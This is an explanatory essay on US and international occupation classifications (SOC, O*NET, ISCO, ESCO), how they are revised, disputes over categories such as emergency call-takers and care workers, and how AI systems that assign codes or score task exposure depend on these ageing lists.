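# When AI Systems Sort Work by an Ageing Official List of Occupations

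## Occupation codes and the AI systems that use them

An occupation code is a number that stands for a kind of work. Governments publish lists of these codes so that different offices count the same people as nurses, for example. The United States uses the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), last revised in 2018, in which 29-1141 means Registered Nurses and 49-3023 means Automotive Service Technicians and Mechanics. Many other countries have their own lists, and the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, publishes one for comparing countries.

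Statisticians created official occupation lists to count workers and report their pay. Some AI developers and researchers now use them to build programs that read a description of someone's work and assign it a code. Others go through an official list of tasks one at a time to estimate how much of a country's work a chatbot could do. Both uses depend on how well the list describes what people do at work, and every list dates from a particular year.

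### Jobs and occupations

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification* (2024), a guide for people proposing changes to the classification, distinguishes jobs from occupations. A job is the set of activities that one person performs at work, and it varies with the size and organisation of the employer. An occupation is a group of jobs that share certain defining tasks. A coronary care nurse in a large city hospital and one in a small rural hospital probably hold different jobs, but both belong to the occupation Registered Nurses.

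To assign an occupation code, a coder has to know what the worker does, because the same job title can fall under more than one code. A "painter" may paint portraits or bridges, and the SOC has a separate code for each (27-1013 and 47-2141).

A taxonomy here means an official list of categories arranged in levels, from broad groups to detailed ones. The SOC is a taxonomy with four levels. The Bureau chairs the committee of federal agencies that maintains it, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget makes the final decisions. Every federal agency that publishes occupational statistics has to use the SOC.

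### Data scientists in the SOC

The digits of an occupation code show its place in the classification. For Data Scientists, 15-2051, the first two digits give the major group, Computer and Mathematical Occupations (15-0000), one of 23. The third digit gives the minor group, Mathematical Science Occupations (15-2000), one of 98. The fourth and fifth digits give the broad occupation, 15-2050, one of 459, and the sixth gives the detailed occupation, one of 867. World of Taxonomy's *Standard Occupational Classification 2018*, an unofficial online copy, places 15-2051 at the fourth and last level.

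Some broad occupations divide into several detailed ones. Agricultural and Food Scientists, for example, includes animal scientists, food scientists and technologists, and soil and plant scientists. Others, such as Data Scientists, contain a single detailed occupation with the same name and members.

Data scientists write a lot of code, but the SOC groups them with mathematicians and puts programmers and database administrators in a different minor group, Computer Occupations (15-1200). A researcher who reports results by minor group will therefore separate people who may work in the same office and do much of the same work.

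Each detailed occupation also has a definition, whose first sentence lists duties that every worker in the category must perform. Data Scientists must develop and implement techniques or analytics applications that turn raw data into meaningful information, using data-oriented programming languages and visualisation software. A later sentence says they "may" create dynamic data reports, so that duty is optional. Under a strict reading, the definition excludes a person who decides what data a company should collect but leaves all the programming to colleagues, even if that person's job title is "data scientist".

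Many jobs fit two occupations or none. When a job fits two, coders following the Bureau's guidelines pick the occupation that requires the most skill or, if the skill levels are about equal, the one that takes up most of the worker's time. Teachers have a separate rule. A sales manager who also sells goes under Sales Managers if managing takes more skill than selling. Workers who fit no detailed occupation go into a residual category, which has "All Other" in its title and a code ending in 9. The residual category nearest to data scientists is 15-2099, Mathematical Science Occupations, All Other.

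The Bureau of Labor Statistics' estimates for May 2019 gave a single figure, 30,810 employees, for data scientists and that residual category combined. Its 2024 figure for data scientists alone is 245,900. Such a steep rise is probably due partly to employers and coders learning to use a new category, as well as to hiring.

### From the SOC to O*NET

The SOC gives each occupation a definition of a few sentences. People who need more detail use O*NET, a free database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that describes the tasks, skills and working conditions of each occupation. O*NET uses the SOC's codes and adds two digits after a point, so Data Scientists changes from 15-2051 to 15-2051.00. Its *Data Scientists* page lists two narrower occupations, Business Intelligence Analysts (15-2051.01) and Clinical Data Managers (15-2051.02).

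With these additions O*NET has 1,016 occupational titles, and it holds data on 923 of them. The other 93 are military occupations and "All Other" categories. An "All Other" category therefore has a code and a head count, but O*NET has no profile of the work people in it do. O*NET occasionally turns part of such a category into a separate occupation, as it did with Blockchain Engineers (15-1299.07), which came from Computer Occupations, All Other.

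AI researchers use O*NET's task statements, which are one-sentence descriptions of pieces of work, more than any other part of O*NET. The *Task Statements* file in the current release, 31.0 (August 2026), has 18,838 of them. Each statement belongs to exactly one occupation, so there are also 18,838 occupation-task pairs. O*NET labels a task "core" if its relevance rating is at least 67% and its average importance is at least 3.0 on a five-point scale, and "supplemental" otherwise.

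O*NET lists sixteen task statements for data scientists, including "Clean and manipulate raw data using statistical software" and "Design surveys, opinion polls, or other instruments to collect data." For most occupations, O*NET collects ratings and other details from people who do the work or from experts on it. According to its *What's New?* page, 912 occupations now have data of this kind. The task list for data scientists instead came from an analyst in 2020, according to the update record that O*NET showed in April 2024. The same sixteen statements were on the occupation's page in May 2025 and again in March 2026, when O*NET still described the profile as partial, with data collection under way.

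Task statements are hard to use for comparing occupations because no two occupations share one. O*NET therefore links the statements to more than 2,000 "detailed work activities", which it groups into 325 intermediate activities and then 41 general ones. One detailed activity for data scientists, "Write computer programming code", also applies to other occupations.

### The international and European lists

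The ILO's list is the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO). The current edition, ISCO-08, groups jobs by the level and specialisation of the skill they require, according to the ILO's *International standard classification of occupations 2008*. The SOC gives more weight to the work itself and uses skill, education or training only in some cases.

The European Union's list, ESCO (European Skills, Competences, Qualifications and Occupations), links its more specific occupations to ISCO-08's groups. It is available in 28 languages and attaches skills to its occupations, whereas O*NET attaches task statements. The latest version, 1.2.1, is a minor update, and ESCO's publisher describes such updates as corrections that add and remove nothing.

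| List | Publisher | Edition | Upper levels | Most detailed categories | Attached descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | US Office of Management and Budget | 2018 | 23 major groups, 98 minor groups, 459 broad occupations | 867 detailed occupations | A short definition of each |
| O*NET | US Department of Labor | Release 31.0, August 2026 | As in the SOC | 1,016 titles, 923 with data | 18,838 task statements |
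| ISCO | ILO | 2008 | 10 major groups, 43 sub-major groups, 130 minor groups | 436 unit groups | A definition of each group |
| ESCO | European Commission | 1.2.1, December 2025 | As in ISCO-08 | 3,039 occupations | 13,939 skills |

The year of the edition matters as much as the size. A code's vintage is the dated edition it comes from, and the same digits can mean different things in different vintages. The SOC committee plans its next revision for 2028.

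### What AI systems do with the codes

The target category is the one developers want a system that assigns codes to output for a given case. The ground truth is the set of labels they treat as correct when they train or score the system. For occupation codes, ground truth is less certain than the name suggests, because it is usually the code that a trained person chose after reading a very short description, and another trained person might well have chosen differently. The system also works from a closed list, so it can pick any category on the list but can't add one.

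Coding survey answers is one of the older uses. Surveys often ask people to describe their work in their own words, and many answers are only two to four words long. An expert codes about 2,700 of these job entries a month, according to Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues (2026) in *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. The paper focuses on health. Researchers use tables that link each occupation code to hazards such as silica dust or welding fumes, so they need each person's code before they can estimate what that person breathed in.

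Most existing coding programs learn from databases that experts have already coded, and they can only output the codes in those databases, which are fewer than those on the official list. OPERAG, built by Langezaal and colleagues, avoids this by working from the coding index, the published guide to a taxonomy's definitions and example job titles. It searches the index for categories that resemble the person's answer, then uses a language model to rank the results and pick a code. On 36,062 job descriptions from a health study, AsiaLymph, OPERAG chose the expert's four-digit code 42.6% of the time, which is hard to interpret without knowing how often experts agree with each other. Although OPERAG dates from 2026, the codes in this test came from ISCO-88, a 1988 edition that ISCO-08 has long since replaced.

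Job adverts and résumés also need occupation codes before anyone can count them by occupation. In *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025) search the text of online job postings for O\*NET's categories to build public data on the labour market, partly because the official database changes infrequently.

A language model and a prompt may be enough to assign occupation codes to résumés. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Career Mobility Analysis* (2025), a study of gender, race and job change in the United States, uses a prompt to get an O*NET code for each job title. The prompt includes the instruction that if nothing suitable exists, "a best or random guess is fine". Its worked examples code an aircraft cabin cleaner as Aircraft Service Attendants (53-6032.00) and a person who was stage manager, director and owner at the Old Vic theatre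 as Producers and Directors (27-2012.00). The model is also told to flag entries with several roles, and entries with roles such as "owner" or "intern" that aren't really occupations, so the data keeps some record of poor fits. But guesses aren't flagged, so users of the finished data can't tell a random code from a well-founded one.

Other systems use the codes to match people with jobs. According to ESCO, its main uses include job search and matching, career guidance and labour-market research. For matching to work across borders, EU countries have to supply vacancies and CVs with ESCO codes. They had until August 2021 to adopt ESCO or connect their national lists to it with a crosswalk, a table that converts the codes of one list into those of another. Some countries used AI tools to make their crosswalks, some used human experts, and ESCO also describes a mixture of the two. A jobseeker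 with the wrong code may never see a suitable vacancy.

AI companies also sort chatbot conversations by task. Since 2025, Anthropic has published figures on which O*NET tasks people's conversations with its chatbot, Claude, most resemble, to see what work people use it for.

The last main use is scoring what AI can do. An exposure score estimates how much of an occupation's work an AI system could do or speed up. Researchers often calculate it by rating each of the occupation's task statements and averaging the ratings. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) reports a score of 1.000, the maximum, for mathematicians, based on eleven task statements, and an average of 0.069 for construction and extraction occupations.

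The Bureau of Labor Statistics describes the SOC as a tool exclusively for statistics and leaves people with other purposes to judge, case by case, whether it suits them. The committee that revises the list does not consider those users' needs. People who build or rely on AI systems that use these codes therefore have to ask what the codes measure, given that trained coders can disagree about which one applies, and what the codes leave out of the work people do. They also have to ask what happens to the system, and to the conclusions people draw from it, when the work changes but the codes don't.

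## How the official lists are built and revised

An official list includes only occupations that meet its makers' rules, and work that thousands of people do can fail to meet those rules. In the United States, statisticians must be able to find the workers in a survey before giving them a category, and they prefer categories that match up with the old ones. A kind of work can therefore have job adverts and training courses for years before it has a code.

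### From census lists to the SOC

The first American lists came from the census. In 1850 census takers began to record the occupation of every free man over fifteen, and officials sorted the answers under more than 300 headings. Later censuses changed the headings, which made it hard to follow an occupation from one decade to the next. Alba Edwards, a statistician at the Census Bureau, regrouped the figures for 1870 to 1940 to make them comparable.

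During the Depression, the US Employment Service needed to match unemployed people with vacancies, and the census headings were too broad for this. The service sent analysts into workplaces to watch people work and record what they did. In 1939 it published the results as the Dictionary of Occupational Titles (DOT), with more than 17,000 definitions. The Department of Labor last revised the DOT in 1991.

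The SOC dates from 1977, but few federal agencies used it in its first two decades. The 2000 edition was the first that all the major federal surveys adopted. The Office of Management and Budget's *1998 Standard Occupational Classification Revision* (1998) contains the committee's proposals for that edition. The committee started from the list that the Bureau of Labor Statistics already used in its survey of employers, and relied heavily on O*NET, which the Department of Labor was then building to replace the DOT.

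Some of the committee's choices look arbitrary from outside. A 1997 draft gave phlebotomists, who take blood samples, an occupation of their own, but the committee then made "phlebotomist" one of the job titles under Healthcare Support Occupations, All Other. Phlebotomists did not get their own code until the 2010 edition, though their work had presumably changed little in between. The committee also split Dancers and Choreographers into two occupations and moved funeral directors from business and financial occupations to management.

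### The rules for a category

The committee now has members from 18 federal agencies and components and works from ten classification principles. In the Office of Management and Budget's *Statistical Policy Directive No. 10 Standard Occupational Classification (SOC)* (2024), it proposed keeping all ten unchanged for 2028.

The list covers work for pay or profit. Someone who works unpaid in a family shop counts, but work that only volunteers do has no category. A few definitions require training as well as duties. Physician assistants, for example, must have graduated from an accredited programme.

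Under the rules, whether supervisors are classified separately from their staff depends on the field. An engineer who supervises other engineers is still classified as an engineer, because the committee assumes that supervisors in professional fields do much the same work as their staff. A cook who supervises other cooks is classified as a first-line supervisor if supervising takes up at least 80% of their working time, and otherwise as a cook, so a change to the rota could change their listed occupation. A program that reads only "senior cook, supervises others" cannot apply the 80% test.

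Under the ninth principle, the list can include a detailed occupation only if the Bureau of Labor Statistics or the Census Bureau can collect and report data on it. In the agencies' household surveys, people describe their work in a few words, and coders usually can't ask them follow-up questions. Business surveys support finer distinctions because employers describe their workers' duties and coders can often ask for more detail. But business surveys miss the self-employed, unpaid family workers and people who work in private households. If an occupation consists mostly of such people, coders have to be able to recognise it from the short answers in a household survey.

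The committee sets no minimum size for an occupation. A small occupation concentrated in one industry or region may show up well in a survey, while a larger one spread thinly across the economy may not. Work that develops around a general-purpose technology such as AI is likely to be hard to survey, since a few people in almost every industry may do it.

The tenth principle, added in the 2018 edition, is that the committee keeps its categories comparable over time "to the extent possible". For the 2000 edition, the committee had to weigh comparability with the past against the wish to reflect real changes in work. None of the ten current principles mentions keeping up with change, although the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gives that as the reason for revising the list.

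### What a proposer has to show

Anyone can propose a new occupation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics asks proposers for ten kinds of information, including the duties that all the workers share, how the occupation differs from existing ones, the job titles in use, the number of workers and the industries that employ them. Proposers can also describe the usual training, licences, tools and professional bodies. The committee gives the most weight to the description of the work.

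Biomechatronics technicians, who look after robots and other automated equipment in plants that make biological medicines, would be hard to classify because they have no Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) code. *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs*, an article from Brookings, a Washington research institute, uses them as an example. Brookings estimates from online résumés that the number of people maintaining machines in pharmaceutical manufacturing rose from about 26,000 in 2008 to 57,000 in 2025. A community college in North Carolina is working with local companies on a course for the role.

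A proposer could probably answer the questions about employers and training. The jobs also cluster in one industry, so a business survey might well find them. It would be harder to show that the work is distinct. Official statistics currently count these workers as industrial machinery mechanics, mechanical engineers or bioengineers, and the committee might decide that the existing definition for mechanics already covers repairing bioreactors. It turned down many proposals in the 2018 revision for that kind of reason. A category that took workers from three old ones would also do badly on continuity.

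When deciding whether to add an occupation, the committee disregards the perceived importance of the workers and doesn't treat comments as votes. During the 2024 comment period, the American Educational Research Association (AERA) asked for a new occupation for education researchers. It argued that they do the same kind of work as other scientists, which is the sort of evidence the committee can use. It also wanted federal data to recognise education research as a scientific field, but the committee would not consider that goal.

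### Comments and decisions

A revision has two rounds of public comment. The Federal Register's *Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) System* (2017), the official notice of the 2018 edition, describes the last revision. OMB opened it in May 2014 with a general request for comments and received about 300. Eight workgroups, each responsible for several major groups, reviewed the comments and agreed on recommendations for the committee.

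In July 2016 OMB published the committee's proposed structure, with new codes, titles and draft definitions. This time OMB received more than 6,300 comments, which raised only about 223 separate issues. After reviewing the comments, the committee sent OMB its final recommendations.

OMB accepted all but one of the committee's recommendations. The committee wanted to keep the title Police, Fire, and Ambulance Dispatchers, but OMB changed it to Public Safety Telecommunicators. In the new edition, 472 of the 867 detailed occupations are unchanged from 2010 and 70 are new. The total rose by only 27, so 43 of the old categories must have gone, presumably because the committee merged, split or replaced them.

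Congress can influence what the committee looks at. Members had been raising the classification of dispatchers and care workers with OMB since 2018, and OMB told the committee to examine both for 2028. The U.S. Senate's *Recognizing the Role of Direct Support Professionals Act* (2026), a bill that a Senate committee approved with amendments in September 2026, would require OMB to consider a separate code for one group of care workers.

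The first round of comments on the 2028 revision closed in August 2024. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' project schedule, *2028 SOC Revision*, gives the committee until the end of 2025 to develop its initial recommendations but sets no date for the notice that will publish them. The Bureau's *Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) System Update* (2025), a notice from September, reported that the committee was still reviewing the first-round comments. The Bureau had not replaced that notice by the end of April 2026, and OMB does not appear to have published a proposed structure since.

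| Edition | First request for comments | Second request for comments | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | May 2006 | May 2008 | January 2009 |
| 2018 | May 2014 | July 2016 | November 2017 |
| 2028 | June 2024 | No date set | Planned for 2027 |

Little time remains before agencies are due to start using the new edition at the beginning of 2028. The Office of Management and Budget (2009) announced the 2010 edition eight months after its second request for comments, and the same step took 16 months for the 2018 edition. If the office published a proposal in January 2027, a similar pace would give a final list between September 2027 and May 2028.

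OMB chose 2028 for the new edition of the SOC because the government is revising its list of industries for 2027, and agencies that use both lists would rather adopt both changes together. OMB plans to review the SOC every ten years after that, so an occupation left out of the 2028 edition probably won't be added until 2038.

In the meantime, the committee can still clarify definitions, decide where new work fits in the existing structure, and add to its Direct Match Title File, a list of job titles that each belong to exactly one detailed occupation. Someone who builds AI agents therefore already has a code, even though no category is named for that work. It is probably the code for software developers or, failing that, Computer Occupations, All Other.

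### How O*NET updates its descriptions

O*NET can change its description of an occupation without waiting for a new edition of the SOC. Its staff sample employers, then sample workers in the occupation at those employers, and send them questionnaires. The questionnaire includes the occupation's current task list, and workers mark whether each task is relevant to their job, how important it is and how often they do it. When workers are hard to sample, O*NET asks experts on the occupation instead. Trained analysts provide most of the ratings of skills and abilities.

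O*NET needs permission to run these surveys, and its *Office of Management and Budget Clearance* page gives the number of occupations in each round. Every round from July 2004 to August 2024 added new data from workers or experts for between 80 and 126 occupations, and the rounds have been yearly since 2007. At about 100 occupations a year, updating all 923 occupations that have data would take more than nine years.

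The annual count also overstates how many task lists O*NET refreshes. In the August 2024 release, 21 of the 101 updated occupations received new data only on skills and abilities. By then, workers or experts had updated 881 occupations at least once, and 771 of those more than once. O*NET has no plans to survey legislators, and it has stopped surveying a few other occupations, including motion picture projectionists and paperhangers.

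Workers can also write in tasks that are missing from the list. *Identification of Emerging Tasks in the O\*NET System* (Klein, Pontikes and colleagues, 2025) describes a revised procedure for handling these suggestions. Reviewers decide whether a suggestion justifies a new task and, if it does, draft a task statement. Text-processing software now does some of the review steps, to speed up the review and let O\*NET produce more new tasks. O\*NET publishes each new statement as an "emerging task" and adds it to later questionnaires, so that workers can rate its relevance, importance and frequency as they do for other tasks.

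Suppose many marketing managers wrote in that they now check AI-written advertising copy. If the reviewers agreed, O*NET would add the task to the marketing managers' list, but the task would have no ratings until the next survey of marketing managers, which could be years away. The procedure also can't create an occupation. If checking AI-written copy became a full-time job, O*NET would still assign the suggestions to the existing occupations under which those workers were coded.

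A panel of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed O*NET in 2010. It criticised the rating scales, which mark levels with examples from unrelated kinds of work, and doubted that people would interpret them the same way. It wanted research on whether workers, experts and analysts give similar ratings for the same occupation. It also thought the Department of Labor should spend its money on the core database and leave career websites and similar tools to others. Brookings reports that the department recently asked the public for ideas on modernising O*NET, including ways to use AI to update tasks and skills faster.

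### Revision in other countries

China has added 121 occupations in eight batches since 2019. In the latest, on 9 September 2026, its Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security and other departments recognised 11 new occupations and 23 specialties within existing ones, according to Xinhua's *China recognizes 11 new occupations as new industries create fresh roles* (2026). The additions include sports data analysts, technicians for robots with built-in AI, and developers of AI agents.

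The last stage can be short. *China set to unveil 12 new occupations* (2026), a China Daily headline from early July, seems to refer to the same batch. If so, about two months passed between the announcement and the decision, and one candidate dropped out.

China's government uses its list to promote training as well as to compile statistics. The ministry writes national standards for training and skills assessment for each new occupation, and it expects official recognition to encourage people to train. Under the SOC's rules, promoting training in a field is not a valid reason to add a category. This difference in purpose probably explains much of the difference in how quickly the two lists are revised, and it makes the two countries' totals of new occupations a poor measure of how fast work is changing in each.

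The ILO revises its list less often than the United States does. It has issued editions of ISCO in 1958, 1968, 1988 and 2008, and national statistical offices then need time to adapt their own lists. Canada reworks the structure of its National Occupational Classification about every ten years, most recently in 2021, and makes smaller changes to titles and descriptions in between. Researchers using Canadian data can therefore keep the same codes for about a decade while the titles and descriptions improve.

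### The case for changing slowly

Statisticians are slow to revise occupation lists, mainly because they want to compare one year with another. Suppose a code covered 100,000 people last year, and this year a new list splits it into two codes covering 70,000 and 40,000 people. The total is 110,000, so researchers can still see that the original group grew by 10%, but they can't tell which of the new occupations grew, because last year's survey didn't separate them.

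A new occupation that draws on several old ones causes more trouble. If it takes 5,000 people from each of three codes, recorded employment in each falls by 5,000 even if nobody has changed jobs. An economist looking for the effects of automation could mistake that for job losses. A crosswalk between the two editions would show that some workers had moved to the new code, but not how many, so someone would have to estimate the number. For this reason the committee prefers new occupations that users can easily trace back to the old list.

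Changing the list is also a large job for the agencies that use it. They have to switch at roughly the same time, or their figures stop matching. Brookings, which complains that new kinds of work are missing from the official data, accepts that consistency is a strength for many purposes.

The argument works well for worker counts and pay. It is weaker when the work inside a category changes, because an unbroken series of figures may then describe people doing different things at the start and at the end. It also does little to justify updating task lists slowly. O*NET could rewrite all sixteen task statements for data scientists without moving anyone to a different code or affecting the employment figures. The main obstacle to faster updates is probably the cost of surveying workers in about 900 occupations.

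## Disputes over who gets a category

Of the more than 6,300 comments on the draft of the 2018 SOC, 4,466 were about the people who answer calls to 911, the US emergency number. The commenters wanted the occupation to have a new title and a different place in the list. According to the committee's summary, they also wanted "recognition, respect, and acknowledgment of their importance". The committee replied in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *SOC Responses* that a place in the SOC "is not based on and does not indicate importance or respect".

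Some people who ask for a code have practical reasons. US employers who hire certain kinds of foreign worker must pay at least the prevailing wage for the occupation, and officials look up that wage by code. In 2014 a commenter asked for separate categories for bioinformaticians, geobiologists and similar workers for this purpose. The committee refused because the SOC is only for statistics, according to its first-round answers in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *SOC Responses*. A later commenter asked it to "keep the funding the same for the 911 Dispatchers", but the committee does not control their funding.

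Most of the larger campaigns are about recognition. Workers see the code as an official description of what they do, while statisticians see it as a way to count people. Workers object when the code groups them with occupations they think are too different from their own.

### Emergency call-takers

Emergency call-takers question callers and record the details, and most also coordinate with police, fire or ambulance crews. The SOC classifies them as Public Safety Telecommunicators under Office and Administrative Support Occupations (43-0000), along with receptionists, bill collectors and customer service representatives. Their associations want them in Protective Service Occupations (33-0000), which includes police officers and firefighters.

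The committee first refused after the 2014 comments, describing the work as "that of a dispatcher, not a first responder". It said most dispatchers were not allowed to give care or advice, or to talk a caller through a procedure.

After the 2016 comments, the committee's researchers read hundreds of dispatcher position descriptions from around the country and found that the most common duty was taking calls and entering information into a system. About 60% of dispatchers also had clerical duties, such as filing or ordering office supplies. The committee argued that protective service work often involves physical tasks, such as guarding or apprehending people, and that the SOC groups workers by type of work rather than by purpose. It also compared injuries. Dispatchers mostly reported overexertion (40%) and slips, trips and falls (39%), while protective service workers were more likely to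 have been injured by another person. Moving the occupation would also interrupt the figures of agencies that publish only broad groups.

The count of duties is the best of these arguments, because the committee's rules call for it and other researchers could repeat it. The injury figures are less relevant because they depend a lot on where people work, and the protective service group already includes casino surveillance officers, many of whom spend their shifts watching monitors. As for continuity, the committee moved personal care aides, a far larger occupation, from personal service to healthcare support in the same edition, so it was willing to interrupt a series for a good enough reason.

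The two sides also disagree about whether most dispatchers can talk callers through procedures. The committee claimed in 2014 that most can't, but did not repeat the claim. A former call-taker quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Public Safety Telecommunicator Reclassification* (2025) remembers guiding people through CPR by phone. If most call centres do this, it is part of the work performed, and the committee should consider it under its own rules. APCO International (2024), an association of public-safety communications officials, argued in its formal comments that reclassification was needed to reflect the modern workforce. The federal government's own 911 programme agrees with the call-takers, and its *FAQ Reclassification of the Public Safety Telecommunicator* describes the office-support label as no longer accurate.

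The call-takers got the title they wanted but stayed in the group they wanted to leave. The committee found "dispatcher" in 93% of the job adverts and position descriptions it checked, and "telecommunicator" in 4%. Among more than 1,000 job titles that people had reported in federal surveys, 43% used "dispatcher" and 17% used some form of "telecommunicator". The committee therefore recommended keeping the old title. OMB overruled it, explaining in the Federal Register that the new title better reflected the full scope of the work.

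Congress has considered the question several times. The U.S. Senate's *Enhancing First Response Act* (2025) would order OMB to move call-takers to protective service within 30 days of enactment. The bill's findings state that the SOC is solely for statistics and classifies people by the work they perform, but the bill gives three reasons for the move: to correct an inaccurate classification, to recognise people who save lives, and to bring the SOC closer to related classification systems. Two House bills are called the 911 SAVES Act. One contains the same order, while the other would only require OMB to consider the change and explain any refusal to Congress.

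The Senate passed its bill unanimously in September 2025. The vote is weak evidence of senators' views on occupation codes, because much of the bill is about how failures in the telephone network are reported. By July 2026 the House had not voted on it, according to APCO International (2026). Later that month a group of representatives asked OMB to make the change in the 2028 edition instead. In their letter, quoted in *Torres and Fitzpatrick Lead Bipartisan Effort* (Office of Rep. Norma Torres, 2026), they call the present classification "inaccurate and a disservice to their lifesaving work".

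The Office of Management and Budget, prompted by Congress, had already put the question to the committee again in its 2024 notice. The committee does not consider how important workers are perceived to be, so the argument that call-takers deserve recognition won't count, whatever Congress thinks of it.

A new code might change little in practice. According to the Congressional Research Service, Torres, a former dispatcher who sponsors the House bills, has written that it would not directly affect state and local pay or benefits. Supporters hope that states would follow the federal example, though reporters have found no evidence that they would. By October 2024, 25 states had already passed laws or resolutions reclassifying call-takers as first responders or another kind of public safety worker. Pennsylvania joined them in 2026 (CBS News, *911 dispatchers classified as first responders under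 new Pennsylvania law*, 2026). Minnesota and Nevada give call-takers the same injury compensation as first responders without officially reclassifying them.

### Care workers

Direct support professionals help people with intellectual and developmental disabilities to live at home, hold jobs and get around. They have no SOC category. The committee refused them one in both rounds for the 2018 edition, because their duties vary widely and overlap with those of home health aides and personal care aides. Coders assign each worker to one of those two occupations or to a different one, depending on what the person does.

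Direct support professionals want recognition too, but they also have a statistical complaint. Official figures group them with other aides, so nobody can tell from those figures how many there are, what they earn or whether their numbers are falling. A state that wanted to know whether it paid them enough to keep them would have to run its own survey. ANCOR's *Capitol Correspondence* (2024), a newsletter from a trade association of disability-service providers, highlighted a possible new code for them in the 2024 notice. A separate Senate bill, the Recognizing the Role of Direct Support Professionals Act, would require OMB to consider one.

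The committee's objection is still serious. Direct support professionals differ from other aides mainly in whom they help and in their aim of making the person more independent. A survey coder reading "helps client with meals and shopping" can't see that aim. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of employers already combines home health aides and personal care aides in a single figure, so a third, similar category would probably be hard to measure.

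In 2016, the committee received 297 comments asking it to add teaching to the definition of childcare workers, move them to the education group, and count those who look after school-age children separately. Another 37 supported leaving them where they were. The committee kept the existing arrangement. It said that childcare workers dress, feed and bathe children and oversee their play, whereas preschool teachers instruct children using a curriculum or lesson plans. It added that a childcare worker who also teaches counts as a teacher.

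That last rule makes the childcare workers' case very hard to prove. If a nursery had ten staff and four of them also ran lessons, coders following the rule would put those four with the preschool teachers, leaving six whose recorded work is feeding, bathing and play. Anyone studying the childcare category would then find little teaching in it and might conclude that the committee was right. The committee used similar reasoning about emergency call-takers when it suggested that those with more advanced duties might belong to a different occupation. Each worker has to be assigned to one occupation, and choosing the one that requires the most skill is reasonable, but it makes the people left in a category poor evidence of how skilled the wider field is.

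Some requests succeeded, but the number of comments had little to do with which ones. Dental hygienists asked to move from the health technologists to the practitioners who diagnose and treat patients, and the committee agreed. It also proposed changing that group's title from "Diagnosing and Treating" to "Diagnosing or Treating", presumably because hygienists treat more than they diagnose.

| Workers | Request for the 2018 edition | Comments | Committee's answer |
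|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency call-takers | Move to protective service | 4,466 | Refused |
| Education researchers | Own category | 537 | Refused |
| Childcare workers | Move to education | 297 | Refused |
| Direct support professionals | Own category | 1 in each round | Refused |
| Dental hygienists | Move to diagnosing and treating group | 4 | Granted |
| Special education teaching assistants | Own category | 1 | Granted |

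### How the DOT rated women's work

The SOC doesn't rate how difficult occupations are. The Dictionary of Occupational Titles (DOT) did, which gave critics something more definite to object to. For its third edition, published in 1965, analysts rated the complexity of each occupation's work with data, people and things, and printed the ratings as the last three digits of its code. A 0 meant the most complex work and an 8 meant no significant relationship. A code ending in 878 therefore meant that the worker had no significant relationship to data or things and that the work with people amounted to "serving" them.

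Witt and Naherny (1975), in *Women's Work—Up from 878*, objected that the DOT gave this rating to foster mothers and nursery school teachers. Critics also pointed out that dog pound attendants rated higher than nursery school teachers. One explanation is that analysts assumed women were naturally skilled with children, so they did not record skills such as settling a quarrel between two children as demands of the job.

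*Work, Jobs, and Occupations* (Miller, Treiman and colleagues, 1980) reports the National Academy of Sciences' review of the DOT, which the Department of Labor had requested. The review found that the third edition had tended to underrate work done mostly by women, and that the fourth edition, of 1977, had corrected much of this. It also found weaknesses in the evidence behind the DOT as a whole, with many definitions based on an analyst's visit to a single workplace or on no visit. The DOT also divided factory work much more finely than clerical and service work, where many women worked. Changing the ratings could not fix that, because it resulted from where the Department had sent its analysts.

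The corrections were uneven. The DOT's last revision, in 1991, rates preschool teachers 227, where the middle digit, for work with people, means "instructing". It rates foster parents 677. By then the scales for data and things ended at 6 and 7, so foster parents still had the lowest possible rating on both. Their definition includes instructing children in good personal and health habits, but their rating for work with people is still "serving", five steps below "instructing".

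### Visible and hidden work

*Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star, 1999) gives a general account of disputes like these, based on studies of how diseases, nursing work and race under apartheid were classified. A list can hold only so many categories, so its makers have to decide which differences between people or activities matter. Organisations then count, pay for and teach the things that have a category, and tend to lose track of the rest. Once the list is built into forms and software, most people who use it never learn that anyone made a choice. Bowker and Star conclude that every category "valorizes some point of view and silences another". They think this is unavoidable and not necessarily bad, but they want list makers to take responsibility for it.

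Their nursing example shows that making work visible can have drawbacks for the people who do it. Researchers at the University of Iowa listed several hundred things nurses do for patients, including using humour, so that hospital records would show work that doctors and accountants overlooked. A hospital with such records can also time the work, set targets for it and decide that someone lower-paid should do it. Direct support professionals might face the same trade-off, since a category of their own could let them show that their pay was low but also make it easier for employers to compare labour costs.

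The statisticians reply that a code records the work someone does, not its worth. This is a sound rule for running the committee. If importance counted, the committee would have to rank nurses against firefighters, and the occupation with the best-organised association would probably win. The reply also fits the call-takers' case quite well. They already have a category, so the official figures show how many there are and what they earn, and moving them would not improve those figures.

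The reply is less convincing as a description of how the committee reaches its decisions, because someone has to decide which parts of a job count as the work. The committee treated physical contact as typical of protective service and gave little weight to keeping a frightened caller on the line. Much of its evidence came from adverts and position descriptions, which employers write, and an employer who thinks of call-taking as clerical will probably list the clerical duties. Even if the committee doesn't rank occupations by importance, it can still adopt other people's views about which skills are worth writing down, as the DOT's analysts seem to have done.

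### What a system learns from these labels

Suppose a developer trains a program on survey answers that experts have coded. One answer reads "911 operator, take emergency calls", and the expert has chosen 43-5031. The program learns to give that code, and anyone scoring it will mark a protective service code as wrong. This is the right result if the program is meant to help the Bureau of Labor Statistics count people as it does now.

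The training data includes occupation codes but not the disputes over them. Thousands of people objected to 43-5031, and OMB overruled its own committee on the title, but in the data it looks just like the code for registered nurses. The program therefore has no information about which codes were widely agreed on and which were settled after an argument. Developers could identify the disputed codes from the committee's published reasons and mark them before training.

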